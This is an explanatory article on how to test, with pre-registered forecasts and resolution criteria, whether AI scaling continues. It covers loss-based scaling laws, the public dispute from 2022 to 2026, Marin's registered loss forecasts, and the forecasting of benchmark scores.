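# Pre-registered predictions and resolution criteria for whether AI scaling continues

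## What does it mean for AI scaling to continue or to hit a wall?

AI scaling means improving AI systems by using more computation, more data and larger models while keeping the basic methods much the same. It has driven much of the progress in large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and people disagree about how long it can continue. Critics expect a "wall", meaning a lasting stop or a sharp fall in the gains from adding resources. Proponents see no sign of one. A great deal of investment and some law depend on who is right. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major regulation of advanced AI, in force or in draft, rests on the belief that ever larger training runs are the main source of new capabilities.

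### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (cited in Heffernan, *The 2030 Compute Landscape*).

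Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, consists of predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model is given "I really like" and the actual next word is "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. Held-out loss is the same average over text that the model did not see in training, which keeps a model from doing well by memorising. Some companies report it as log-perplexity.

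Developers rarely publish the held-out loss of their best models, but OpenAI did in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models, all on a sample of the company's own code. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 percent. The model that Pachocki credits with "groundbreaking results" in mathematics has a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to 47 percent.

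A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs to relate loss to compute, model size or data. It is usually a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the best-known early version for language models in 2020. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) explain in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that engineers routinely use these laws to compare designs on small models and datasets, because they expect the results to carry over to the full-sized run.

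Loss cannot fall to zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. It approaches a minimum called the loss floor, and Pachocki concedes that OpenAI does not know where the floor lies for its own data. He expects measured progress to slow as models near the floor, and smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability. This makes it harder to prove a wall from a flattening loss curve, since the curve flattens near the floor even if the scaling law holds.

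Developers now also add compute in post-training and inference. Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model performs tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Kaplan (2026), who is now at Anthropic, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models learn in post-training. Inference compute is what a model uses while answering. "Reasoning" models use a lot of it because they work through many intermediate steps before answering. Held-out loss doesn't capture either use of compute. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, and Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning raises ability drastically without lowering loss.

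### Four claims under one phrase

A person who says that scaling continues may mean any of four things, and "wall" changes its meaning accordingly.

| Name | What the person claims | What a wall would look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss claim | Held-out loss keeps falling along the fitted scaling law as training compute grows | Loss levels off well before the floor, or drifts above the fitted curve |
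| Ability claim | Scores on tests of ability keep rising with compute | Developers add compute and scores barely move |
| Spending claim | Developers keep increasing the compute they use | Runs stop growing for want of money, power, chips or data |
| AGI claim | More compute will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses human cognition | Systems improve but still lack something that compute does not supply |

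Loss can keep falling while abilities stop improving. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of scaling, gave examples in his 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He cited research at DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper in which bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

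Models can also improve with little change in loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. However, OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell whether the scaling law failed in those years or whether OpenAI mostly used its extra compute elsewhere. Mowshowitz also passes on a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between the older and newer models, which could distort the comparison.

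Spending can rise even when results disappoint. Caputo describes roughly this situation at the end of 2024, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big pretraining runs, but companies kept making huge investments.

The AGI claim could in principle come true after loss has stopped falling. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, even under an agreed cap on loss, though this is conjecture. Marcus, by contrast, argues that a model can keep getting better at predicting words without ever reaching comprehension.

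Scores also rise for reasons other than compute, which further complicates the ability claim. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public datasets and public model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the exact ratios may not hold at the frontier. Still, a year-to-year rise in benchmark scores is weak evidence that more compute caused it.

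### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin instead distinguish two hypotheses. Their weak scaling hypothesis is the loss claim, that held-out loss falls as a power law of compute. It is clearly refutable, because measurements could fail to fit such a curve. They also call it uninteresting, because few people would care about loss if lower loss did not seem to come with greater ability.

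Under the strong scaling hypothesis, new cognitive abilities also emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Most of the excitement and worry about scaling concerns this version, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute it in its current form. Unless its defenders specify which ability will appear and at what scale, a larger model that lacks the ability is not evidence against the hypothesis, because an even larger one might have it.

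OpenAI's forecast has this problem. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. An outsider with access to the data could check whether a model reaches 0.70, but it is much harder to say what would show that the expected capabilities had not appeared. Mowshowitz quotes a similar complaint about the whole chart from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

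Emergence may also depend on how researchers score answers. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which apparently sudden jumps in arithmetic skill vanished when the researchers measured how close each answer came instead of marking it right or wrong. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 33 percent of the time. At 95 percent per digit, it gets the whole answer right 77 percent of the time, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers use several metrics and register their predictions beforehand. Their objection mostly doesn't apply to the ability claim once a prediction specifies the test, the scoring method and the amount of compute.

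### The dispute from 2022 to 2026

The terms of this argument come from Marcus's March 2022 essay. He wrote that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, and might stop holding, as Moore's law (the long-running trend in computer chips) arguably had. He also argued that scaling had improved the prediction of words, which is not comprehension, and that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". These points cover the loss claim, the AGI claim and the ability claim, but he attached no number or date to any of them.

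The replies to the essay were no more exact. Marcus collected some of them three years later in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked that cars with AI-powered driving assistance were not hitting walls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Two months after the essay, Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, declared "The Game is Over!" and said that only scaling was left to do.

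In late 2024, people inside the industry began to voice doubts about scaling. The investor Marc Andreessen said that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws were empirical observations and that some scepticism was healthy. Caputo, summarising press reports from the time, writes that several prominent researchers favoured a shortage of text as the explanation. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models seemed to train on about 15 trillion, which would allow at most a twentyfold increase. He adds that not everyone accepted the reports.

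Companies responded by putting more compute into reasoning, and benchmark scores kept rising. Nadella presented this as the next major development. Marcus agreed that reasoning was something new to scale, but took the need for it as an admission that the old kind of scaling had stopped working. He pointed to Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of its predecessor and still made elementary mistakes. In 2025 the launch of GPT-5 disappointed many users, and then Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, as seeing "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", though he thought a stall was the less likely outcome.

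The newest evidence on loss favours the proponents. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a two-part line to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Kaplan responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls. However, the faster period covers less than a year, and Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and compute investments without saying how much each contributed. Pretraining at these two companies has clearly not stopped improving, but both curves plot loss against time, so they can't show whether it is still falling along a scaling law.

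Sceptics, meanwhile, have concentrated on what the models can do. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relays the finding of Stanford's long-running study of AI that scaling is hitting limits. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI systems can finish in real research work are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. His data measure task length, not loss, so his argument could hold even if loss keeps falling.

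### Fixing the test in advance

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the early 2010s, when many published findings could not be reproduced. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) draws lessons from that episode for AI research. One cause was HARKing, or "hypothesizing after results are known", in which a researcher looks at the data and then presents what they found as what they had predicted. Another was selective reporting. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists cited in the paper, 54 percent admitted to HARKing and 67 percent to selective reporting. The main remedy was pre-registration, which means publishing a date-stamped prediction and the method of checking it before the result exists.

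People arguing about scaling can easily switch measures or change the claim. A commentator can cite loss in years when it falls and benchmarks in years when it doesn't. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. That was one of its arguments, but the essay also raised the possibility that returns were already diminishing, and a reader who checks only the AGI claim will judge it more kindly. Proponents can also change the claim by counting gains from reasoning or better data as successes for scaling, a word that in 2020 meant bigger pretraining runs.

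To produce a verdict, pre-registration also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a forecast or bet comes out, and a resolver, the person, panel or source that applies them. For a forecast that a model will reach a held-out loss of 0.70 by the end of 2027, the criteria would have to specify the text and the tokenizer, and the resolver would need access to both. OpenAI measures loss on its private code, and Microsoft has reported a score on the same set, but only with OpenAI's permission. Even with clear criteria and access, disputes could remain. Larsen and colleagues, who discuss loss as a basis for limits on development, note that a developer might change its tokenizer or train for an objective other than predicting the next token, and it could be unclear whether this counted as gaming the measure. In their extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z could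 be highly capable, but its measured loss would be infinite. They want a third party to adjudicate, and note that Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

Good criteria do not guarantee a good test. Bell and Kampman point out that a pre-registered analysis is still only one of many reasonable analyses, and the others might have led to a different conclusion. Two people can also agree on a benchmark in advance, resolve the question without dispute, and then find that the benchmark did not measure what they disagreed about.

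Attempts to test scaling in this way fall into four groups. In a loss forecast, researchers fit a scaling law to small training runs and commit to a predicted loss for a much larger run before it finishes, which directly tests the loss claim. A dated threshold is a published prediction that AI will reach a stated level of ability, often a benchmark score, by a stated time. In a public bet, two people on opposite sides have to agree on the criteria, though each wants the other to lose. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, many people assign probabilities to dated questions, on some sites by betting money. These questions range from the size of the next training run to the arrival of general AI, so they cover the spending claim and the AGI claim, about which a loss forecast provides little evidence.

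## Can the loss of a larger training run be forecast before it starts?

The loss of a larger training run can be forecast before it starts, within limits. In 2026 Marin, a project that trains language models in public, forecast the loss of a training run from pilot runs that used 300 times less compute, and the result came within 0.2 percent of the forecast. Its forecasts for two later models came within 1 percent. Each of these forecasts can be checked against a single number. But Marin's runs are small by the standards of the leading companies, and OpenAI published the best-known forecast for a frontier model, GPT-4, only after it had finished the model.

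### From pilot runs to a published number

A forecaster starts by fixing a recipe. It covers the model's design, the mixture of training text, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training) and rules for choosing settings at every scale. One such setting is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. The forecaster then trains a series of small models under this recipe, the pilot runs, at several levels of compute and records the final held-out loss of each. The next step is to fit a curve to these losses, most simply

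L(C) = L_floor + A · C^(−a)

L(C) is the loss after training with compute C, and L_floor is the loss the curve approaches as compute grows. The amplitude A is the height of the loss above the floor when C equals 1, and the exponent a sets how fast that gap closes. The forecaster chooses the values of L_floor, A and a that bring the curve as close as possible to the pilot runs, then publishes the curve's value at the compute of the large run. After training the large model, the forecaster compares its loss with the published value.

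The power law applies to the gap between the loss and the floor. Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies this gap by 10^(−a). Suppose the floor is 1.80, A is 0.60 and a is 0.10, with compute measured in multiples of the largest pilot run. That run then has a loss of 2.40. Ten times the compute shrinks the gap from 0.60 to 0.477, for a loss of 2.277, and a hundred times shrinks it to 0.379, for a loss of 2.179. The first tenfold step lowers the loss by 0.123 and the second by only 0.098, even though the law holds perfectly. Halving the gap takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, or 1,024 times when a is 0.10.

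Now suppose that something changes beyond the reference run.

| Compute | The law holds | The exponent halves to 0.05 | Improvement stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1x | 2.400 | 2.400 | 2.400 |
| 10x | 2.277 | 2.335 | 2.400 |
| 100x | 2.179 | 2.277 | 2.400 |

If the exponent halves, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss only as much as a tenfold increase should have. Most people would call that a sharp drop in gains, but it wouldn't count as a wall if a wall is defined as no improvement, because each larger model is still better than the last. Someone who had published a forecast of 2.277 for the loss of the tenfold run would see the change, because the actual loss would be 2.335, about 2.5 percent higher.

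A forecaster whose past errors were around 0.2 percent could easily tell these cases apart, because 0.2 percent of 2.277 is less than 0.005 and the difference is 0.058. A forecaster with errors of 1 percent could also do so, but would miss a milder slowdown. If the exponent fell from 0.10 to 0.09, the hundredfold run would end at a loss of 2.196 instead of 2.179, a difference of 0.8 percent, which only the more accurate forecaster could detect.

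Small percentage differences in loss also correspond to large differences in compute. In the example, a hundredfold run that finished 1 percent above its forecast would have the loss that the law predicts for a run with 57 times the reference compute. A run 0.2 percent above its forecast would match one with 89 times. A forecast judged correct "within 1 percent" could therefore hide a shortfall equivalent to over 40 percent of the run's compute.

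### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made the method widely known in March 2023 with its GPT-4 technical report, which described how the company had extrapolated GPT-4's final loss from models trained by the same methods with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, as it did again for the figures it released in 2026. In the report's chart, a curve fitted only to the smaller models passes close to GPT-4's measured loss.

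Outsiders could not verify OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI published the curve after it had finished the model, and it pointed to no date-stamped forecast. The chart expresses compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the report omits the model's size, its training compute and the make-up of its data. If the company's account is accurate, the chart is good evidence that loss followed a power law over a very wide range of compute under OpenAI's training recipe. The forecast was not pre-registered, because it appeared together with the result.

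In the same report OpenAI said it planned to register predictions of its models' abilities before large training runs began, and hoped that others would do the same. Its 2026 figures don't carry out that plan for loss, because they give measured losses for existing models and include no forecast of which run will reach the level at which Pachocki expects new abilities or how much compute that run will need.

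### How Marin registers a forecast

Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and the non-profit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. The project publishes its code, data recipes, model weights and training logs. It does much of its planning in public discussion threads, called issues, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Marin's staff open an issue for an experiment, describe what they intend to do, and post the results in the same thread. GitHub dates every comment and marks edited ones, so anyone can check whether a forecast came before the result.

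Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links dozens of these issues to training logs, often with a one-line conclusion. Some conclusions are unflattering, such as "not worth it compared to our heuristic version" for a technique that the team tried for scaling laws. The list leaves out experiments that produced neither a run nor a report, so it is not a full record of what the team planned. It does include failures that a company would normally keep private.

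Marin also streams the loss live during its largest runs. Together with the public issue, this lets outsiders see a bad run as it happens, whereas a forecaster who trains in private can drop one and publish only the next.

### Delphi and the runs that followed

Marin's first scaling suite, Delphi, consists of a training recipe, a set of models trained under it, and a scaling law. According to the project's model card, the suite ranges from 3 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^23 FLOP. The team fitted the law to runs of up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP and registered a forecast of the loss for the largest run, which used roughly 300 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The final loss came within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

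The recipe for choosing model sizes relies on IsoFLOP runs, which use the same compute to train models of different sizes. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a larger model must train on less text for the same compute. One of Delphi's runs at 3 × 10^20 FLOP trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. Marin reports that the largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter. Researchers compare runs with the same compute to find the size that gives the lowest loss, and the scaling law describes how that lowest loss falls as compute grows.

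All other training settings also have to scale by rule. Delphi lowers the learning rate for longer runs by a factor of (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If the team had tuned the large run by hand, a good or bad result could have reflected how well it was tuned, and the forecast would have meant less. The team also trained models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP from several random starting points to see how much of any error was due to chance.

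In spring 2026 Marin registered a forecast for a different kind of model, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, and trained on a trillion tokens with about 10^23 FLOP. According to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, the team registered a loss of 2.252 when it launched the run. David Hall, who founded Marin with Percy Liang, reports that the run finished within 1 percent of the forecast, but his *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) doesn't include the final loss. According to a one-line summary that accompanies Liang's post on the aggregator site Backlist, the run beat its forecast. If both accounts are right, the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.252.

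A second mixture-of-experts run, Snowball, used about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that its loss was also within 1 percent of the target. Larry Dial, who led the design of these models, cautions against comparing the two runs' losses. Snowball's training mixture contained more code, which is easier to predict, and this lowers its loss independently of compute.

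Marin's largest test began in August 2026 with a model of 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The team again extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller. This time it forecast the final score on Paloma, a public benchmark that measures a model's loss on many kinds of text. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) links to the forecast in a GitHub comment. The run was to cover 18 trillion tokens, and by the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token that comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some 25 times Delphi's largest run. (The same approximation gives Dial's figures for the two earlier mixture-of-experts runs.)

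On 3 September Hall described the run as going "almost boringly well" and in line with the predictions. It finished on 5 November, but before then the team twice changed the data mixture and twice lengthened the stretches of text on which the model trained. Open Athena had announced in advance that it would keep improving the model during training, so it called its forecast a lower bound on performance, which means an upper bound on loss. A final loss well below that bound would be good for the model's users but would be weak evidence about whether the scaling law was accurate, because the forecast was not meant to be exact. The test remains pending until somebody compares the final Paloma score with the registered one.

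### A held-out check from particle physics

The same method works outside language. *Predict before you train* (Uslu, Nachman and Ré, 2026) applied it to models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in particle accelerators. Each model had to assign each simulated jet to one of 210 categories, and its loss was calculated as for a language model, with categories in place of tokens.

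They used a formula with two separate resources, which comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla study:

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + L_floor

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The physicists fitted the formula to 136 combinations of model size and compute, none using more than 3 × 10^18 FLOP. They then trained five larger models, using up to 113 times that compute, and compared the losses with the formula's predictions.

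| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10^19 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10^19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10^20 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10^20 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The forecasts are impressive, and the largest error is for the model closest to the pilot runs. But the loss fell by only 3.5 percent from the smallest of the five models to the largest, so an error of 0.66 percent is about a fifth of the whole improvement. Between the two largest models, the formula predicted a drop of 0.0066, and the loss fell by 0.0051, about three quarters as much. The shortfall might be noise, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell whether returns were starting to fall.

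This was a held-out test, not a public pre-registration. Uslu and colleagues say they fitted the law before training the five models, but they published the forecasts together with the results, so readers have to rely on their account of the order. They also report loss on the training data. That is as good as held-out loss for the pilot runs, which used no jet more than once. The five large models went through the data about 2.8 times, so part of their loss comes from jets they had already been trained on.

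### Why the error grows with distance

A small error in the exponent changes the forecast little near the pilot runs but more at larger compute. If the true exponent in the worked example could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.11, the forecast loss spans a range of about 0.022 at ten times the reference compute and about 0.035 at a hundred times. The gap to the floor also shrinks, so the uncertainty grows from about 5 percent of that gap to about 9 percent. Zhao and Ren show the same pattern with simulated pilot runs and add that uncertainty about the floor widens the range further.

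Larger pilot runs improve a forecast because they shorten the extrapolation to the target run. Using only very small pilots saves compute but makes the forecast less accurate. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* is a web page of adjustable charts for midtraining, a stage in which developers continue training a pretrained model on more specialised text. It lets readers remove the largest small runs from the fit. The forecasts for runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP get worse when the fit includes only runs up to 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the fit collapses when that limit is lowered further.

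The loss floor is hard to estimate because the losses of pilot runs are far above it. Uslu and colleagues' fit put the floor at practically zero, but other reasonable ways of fitting the same data gave values up to about 0.2 and matched the pilot runs almost equally well.

Suppose the forecaster in the worked example has only two pilot runs, one at the reference compute with a loss of 2.400 and one at a tenth of it with a loss of 2.555. A power law with no floor passes exactly through both. It predicts a loss of 2.254 at ten times the reference compute and 2.117 at a hundred times, while the real values are 2.277 and 2.179. The hundredfold run would finish 2.9 percent worse than forecast, and scaling would seem to have faltered even though the law had not changed. A third pilot run at a hundredth of the reference compute would have revealed the mistake, since the real loss there is 2.751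 and the floorless curve gives 2.721. Zhao and Ren recommend checking the pilot runs for such drifting errors, and keeping some runs out of the fit as a test, before committing a large budget.

A fit that puts the floor too low tends to underestimate loss at large scale. Three of the five particle-physics forecasts, including the one that extrapolated furthest, were too low. A floor set too low is a plausible cause, though errors this small could have others.

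Published error ranges often leave out this kind of uncertainty. The physicists estimated the exponent for data, β, at 0.057 to 0.063 by refitting the formula on random subsets of their runs. That range assumes a floor near zero, and they report that β could be as large as about 0.09 with a higher floor. Zhao and Ren's 90 percent band likewise assumes that the floor is known and that the power law is right. If such assumptions are wrong, results will fall outside the range far more often than its stated confidence level implies. Forecasters should therefore state the assumptions behind any range they publish.

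The simple formula in C also leaves out how compute is divided between parameters and tokens. It works for a series of runs that all use the best model size for their amount of compute, or that all keep the same ratio of tokens to parameters, but the loss of a run with another ratio may deviate from the curve. Marin's large runs have very different ratios. Delphi's largest model was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, the 129-billion-parameter model on about 60 per active parameter, the 535-billion-parameter model on about 780, and Snowball on about 5,000. Snowball and the 129-billion-parameter model used nearly the same compute, so a formula based only on compute would predict nearly the same loss for both.

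Small models are cheaper to run, so developers have good reason to train them for a long time. Marin warns in its card for Delphi that the recipe aims at the lowest loss for a given training budget and does not consider the cost of use. The two-part formula handles unusual ratios of model size to data better, which is why the physicists could use it for models far larger than the best size for their data. But in the formula a larger model always does better on the same data, whereas a real model with too many parameters can memorise its training data and get worse at predicting anything new.

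### What a miss can mean

A large run can miss its forecast because the scaling law is wrong, because the training recipe stopped working at the new scale, or because the data differed from the data in the pilot runs. The loss curve alone rarely shows which of these caused the miss.

In 2025, Marin trained an earlier model of 32 billion parameters without the preparation that preceded the later runs. The team started training and made changes along the way, and Hall admits that they improvised the settings. According to Marin's retrospective, the loss behaved roughly as expected for about 70,000 steps, though with frequent sudden spikes. Some outside commentators told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team limited the size of the model's adjustments in several ways, which reduced the spikes but did not remove them. By step 80,000 the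 spikes had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal records helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimizer also failed.

The team solved the problem by adding QK-Norm to the model and continuing from the existing weights. QK-Norm keeps certain numbers inside the attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) from growing too large. The loss jumped once, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. The whole run used about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-operations approximation. An observer who had stopped watching at step 80,000 could easily have concluded that scaling had failed short of that total, when the fault was in the training recipe.

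Later in the same run, near step 190,000, the loss on the training text shifted and stayed shifted, while the loss on held-out text did not move. The cause was a weak shuffling method that fed the model batches of related documents. The team went back to step 160,000 with a better shuffle and a cleaner mixture of mathematical texts, and the problem went away. This accident would have made a registered forecast of training loss miss, but it would not have affected a forecast of held-out loss. Strictly read, however, the held-out forecast would not have applied after the restart either, because the finished model had a different design, data and shuffle from the one that started.

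Faults in a training recipe can go unnoticed in small models, and Marin looked for them before launching the 535-billion-parameter run. Dial's team tested one way of handling the model's word representations that looked fine at first. When they raised the learning rate for that part by 20 percent, in a model trained with 9 × 10^18 FLOP, the largest spikes in the training signal rose from about 6 times the typical value to about 60 times. At 40 percent, they reached about 700 times. Another fault, a calculation error, occurred once in 10,000 steps in one run out of ten. A fault that rare is easy to miss in a pilot run but likely to occur in a run of several months.

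Dial says the team favoured architectures close to those of the earlier runs because those had proved stable, and that any departure had to offer enough benefit to make up for the lost evidence. That is sensible for a team with one chance to train its biggest model, but it means that Marin's record consists of recipes its staff picked partly for being predictable. The successes show that a careful team can forecast the loss of runs up to a few hundred times larger than its pilots. They don't show how often an untested recipe would match its forecast, and the 32-billion-parameter run suggests that it would do so less often.

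A loss below the forecast is also a miss, because the forecast tests whether the scaling law describes the relation between compute and loss. If Marin's 129-billion-parameter model did beat its forecast of 2.252, that would be a good result for Marin but would still count against the law. A surprisingly low loss usually means that something other than compute has improved, such as the data or the optimizer.

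The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's published losses in 2026 shows how large such a miss could be. A forecaster who extended the old trend in 2025 would have badly underestimated progress, an error that favors proponents of scaling.

### How far the public tests are from the frontier

Delphi's largest run used 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU threshold. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about three times as much. Delphi's forecast extrapolated far beyond its own pilot runs, but other developers had passed that scale years earlier, and nobody seriously expected scaling to fail there.

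The leading models use far more compute than Delphi. Each main GPT model used to take roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to keep up that pace, ten thousand times what Delphi used. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 actually used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and the compute of later models has only been estimated. Even a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would use a thousand times Delphi's compute. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run reduces the gap to 10^27 FLOP to about 400-fold. That is still more than the 300-fold range over which Marin has so far shown that its forecasts work, and the large runs would have to follow Marin's recipe for the forecasts to apply.

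The companies could run a registered test at the frontier for little extra money, because they already need pilot runs for planning, and pilots 300 times smaller than the main run cost little by comparison. The obstacle is secrecy. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated even to release losses for finished models, because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Competitors would learn more from a forecast with a compute figure attached, months before the model was ready.

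## Can benchmark scores be forecast from training compute too?

Arguments about scaling are mostly about what models can do, and the usual evidence is a benchmark score. Researchers can forecast these scores from training compute, but the forecasts are usually off by several percentage points. The errors grow quickly when the pilot runs are too weak to score above chance or when the developer changes the training recipe.

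### How a smooth loss becomes an uneven score

Suppose a model answers a four-option question by picking the option it rates most probable. It assigns 20 percent to the right answer and 35 percent to one of the wrong answers, so it gets the question wrong. After more training it assigns 30 percent to the right answer, but it will keep getting the question wrong until the right answer overtakes the wrong one. A soft measure of ability, such as the probability of the right answer, can therefore show progress long before a hard measure, such as whether the model answered correctly.

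A benchmark contains hundreds of questions, and models reach the tipping point on the easy ones first. The overall score therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It stays at chance, climbs, and levels off near the top. Researchers often describe the curve with a logistic function of the loss L:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above that, L₀ is the loss at which it has gained half of a, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The table applies this formula to the worked example used for loss forecasts, with a floor of 1.80 and an exponent of 0.10. It assumes b = 25 percent, a = 75 points, L₀ = 2.20 and k = 30.

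| Compute | Loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1x | 2.400 | 25% |
| 10x | 2.277 | 32% |
| 100x | 2.179 | 74% |
| 1,000x | 2.101 | 96% |
| 10,000x | 2.039 | 99% |

Loss follows its scaling law exactly throughout, but someone who saw only the benchmark scores might report a wall after the first tenfold step, a breakthrough after the second and another wall after the fourth.

Where the curve is steep, a small error in the loss forecast also produces a large error in the score forecast. If the hundredfold run finished with a loss 1 percent above its forecast, its score would be 62 percent instead of 74.

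### Forecasts in two steps

In a two-step forecast, the forecaster fits a smooth curve from compute to loss or another soft measure, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score. Marin used this method to forecast Delphi's results on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks, marked by running the code) and GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems). The soft measure was the log-probability of each option for multiple-choice questions, and the loss per byte of text for tasks in which the model writes out an answer.

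Marin warns that hard scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even while the probabilities improve smoothly. Delphi's small models couldn't show how the probabilities translate into hard scores, so the team fitted that relation using models from outside the suite. This works only if the same relation holds for Delphi. Marin's model card gives an error for the loss forecast but not for the benchmark forecasts.

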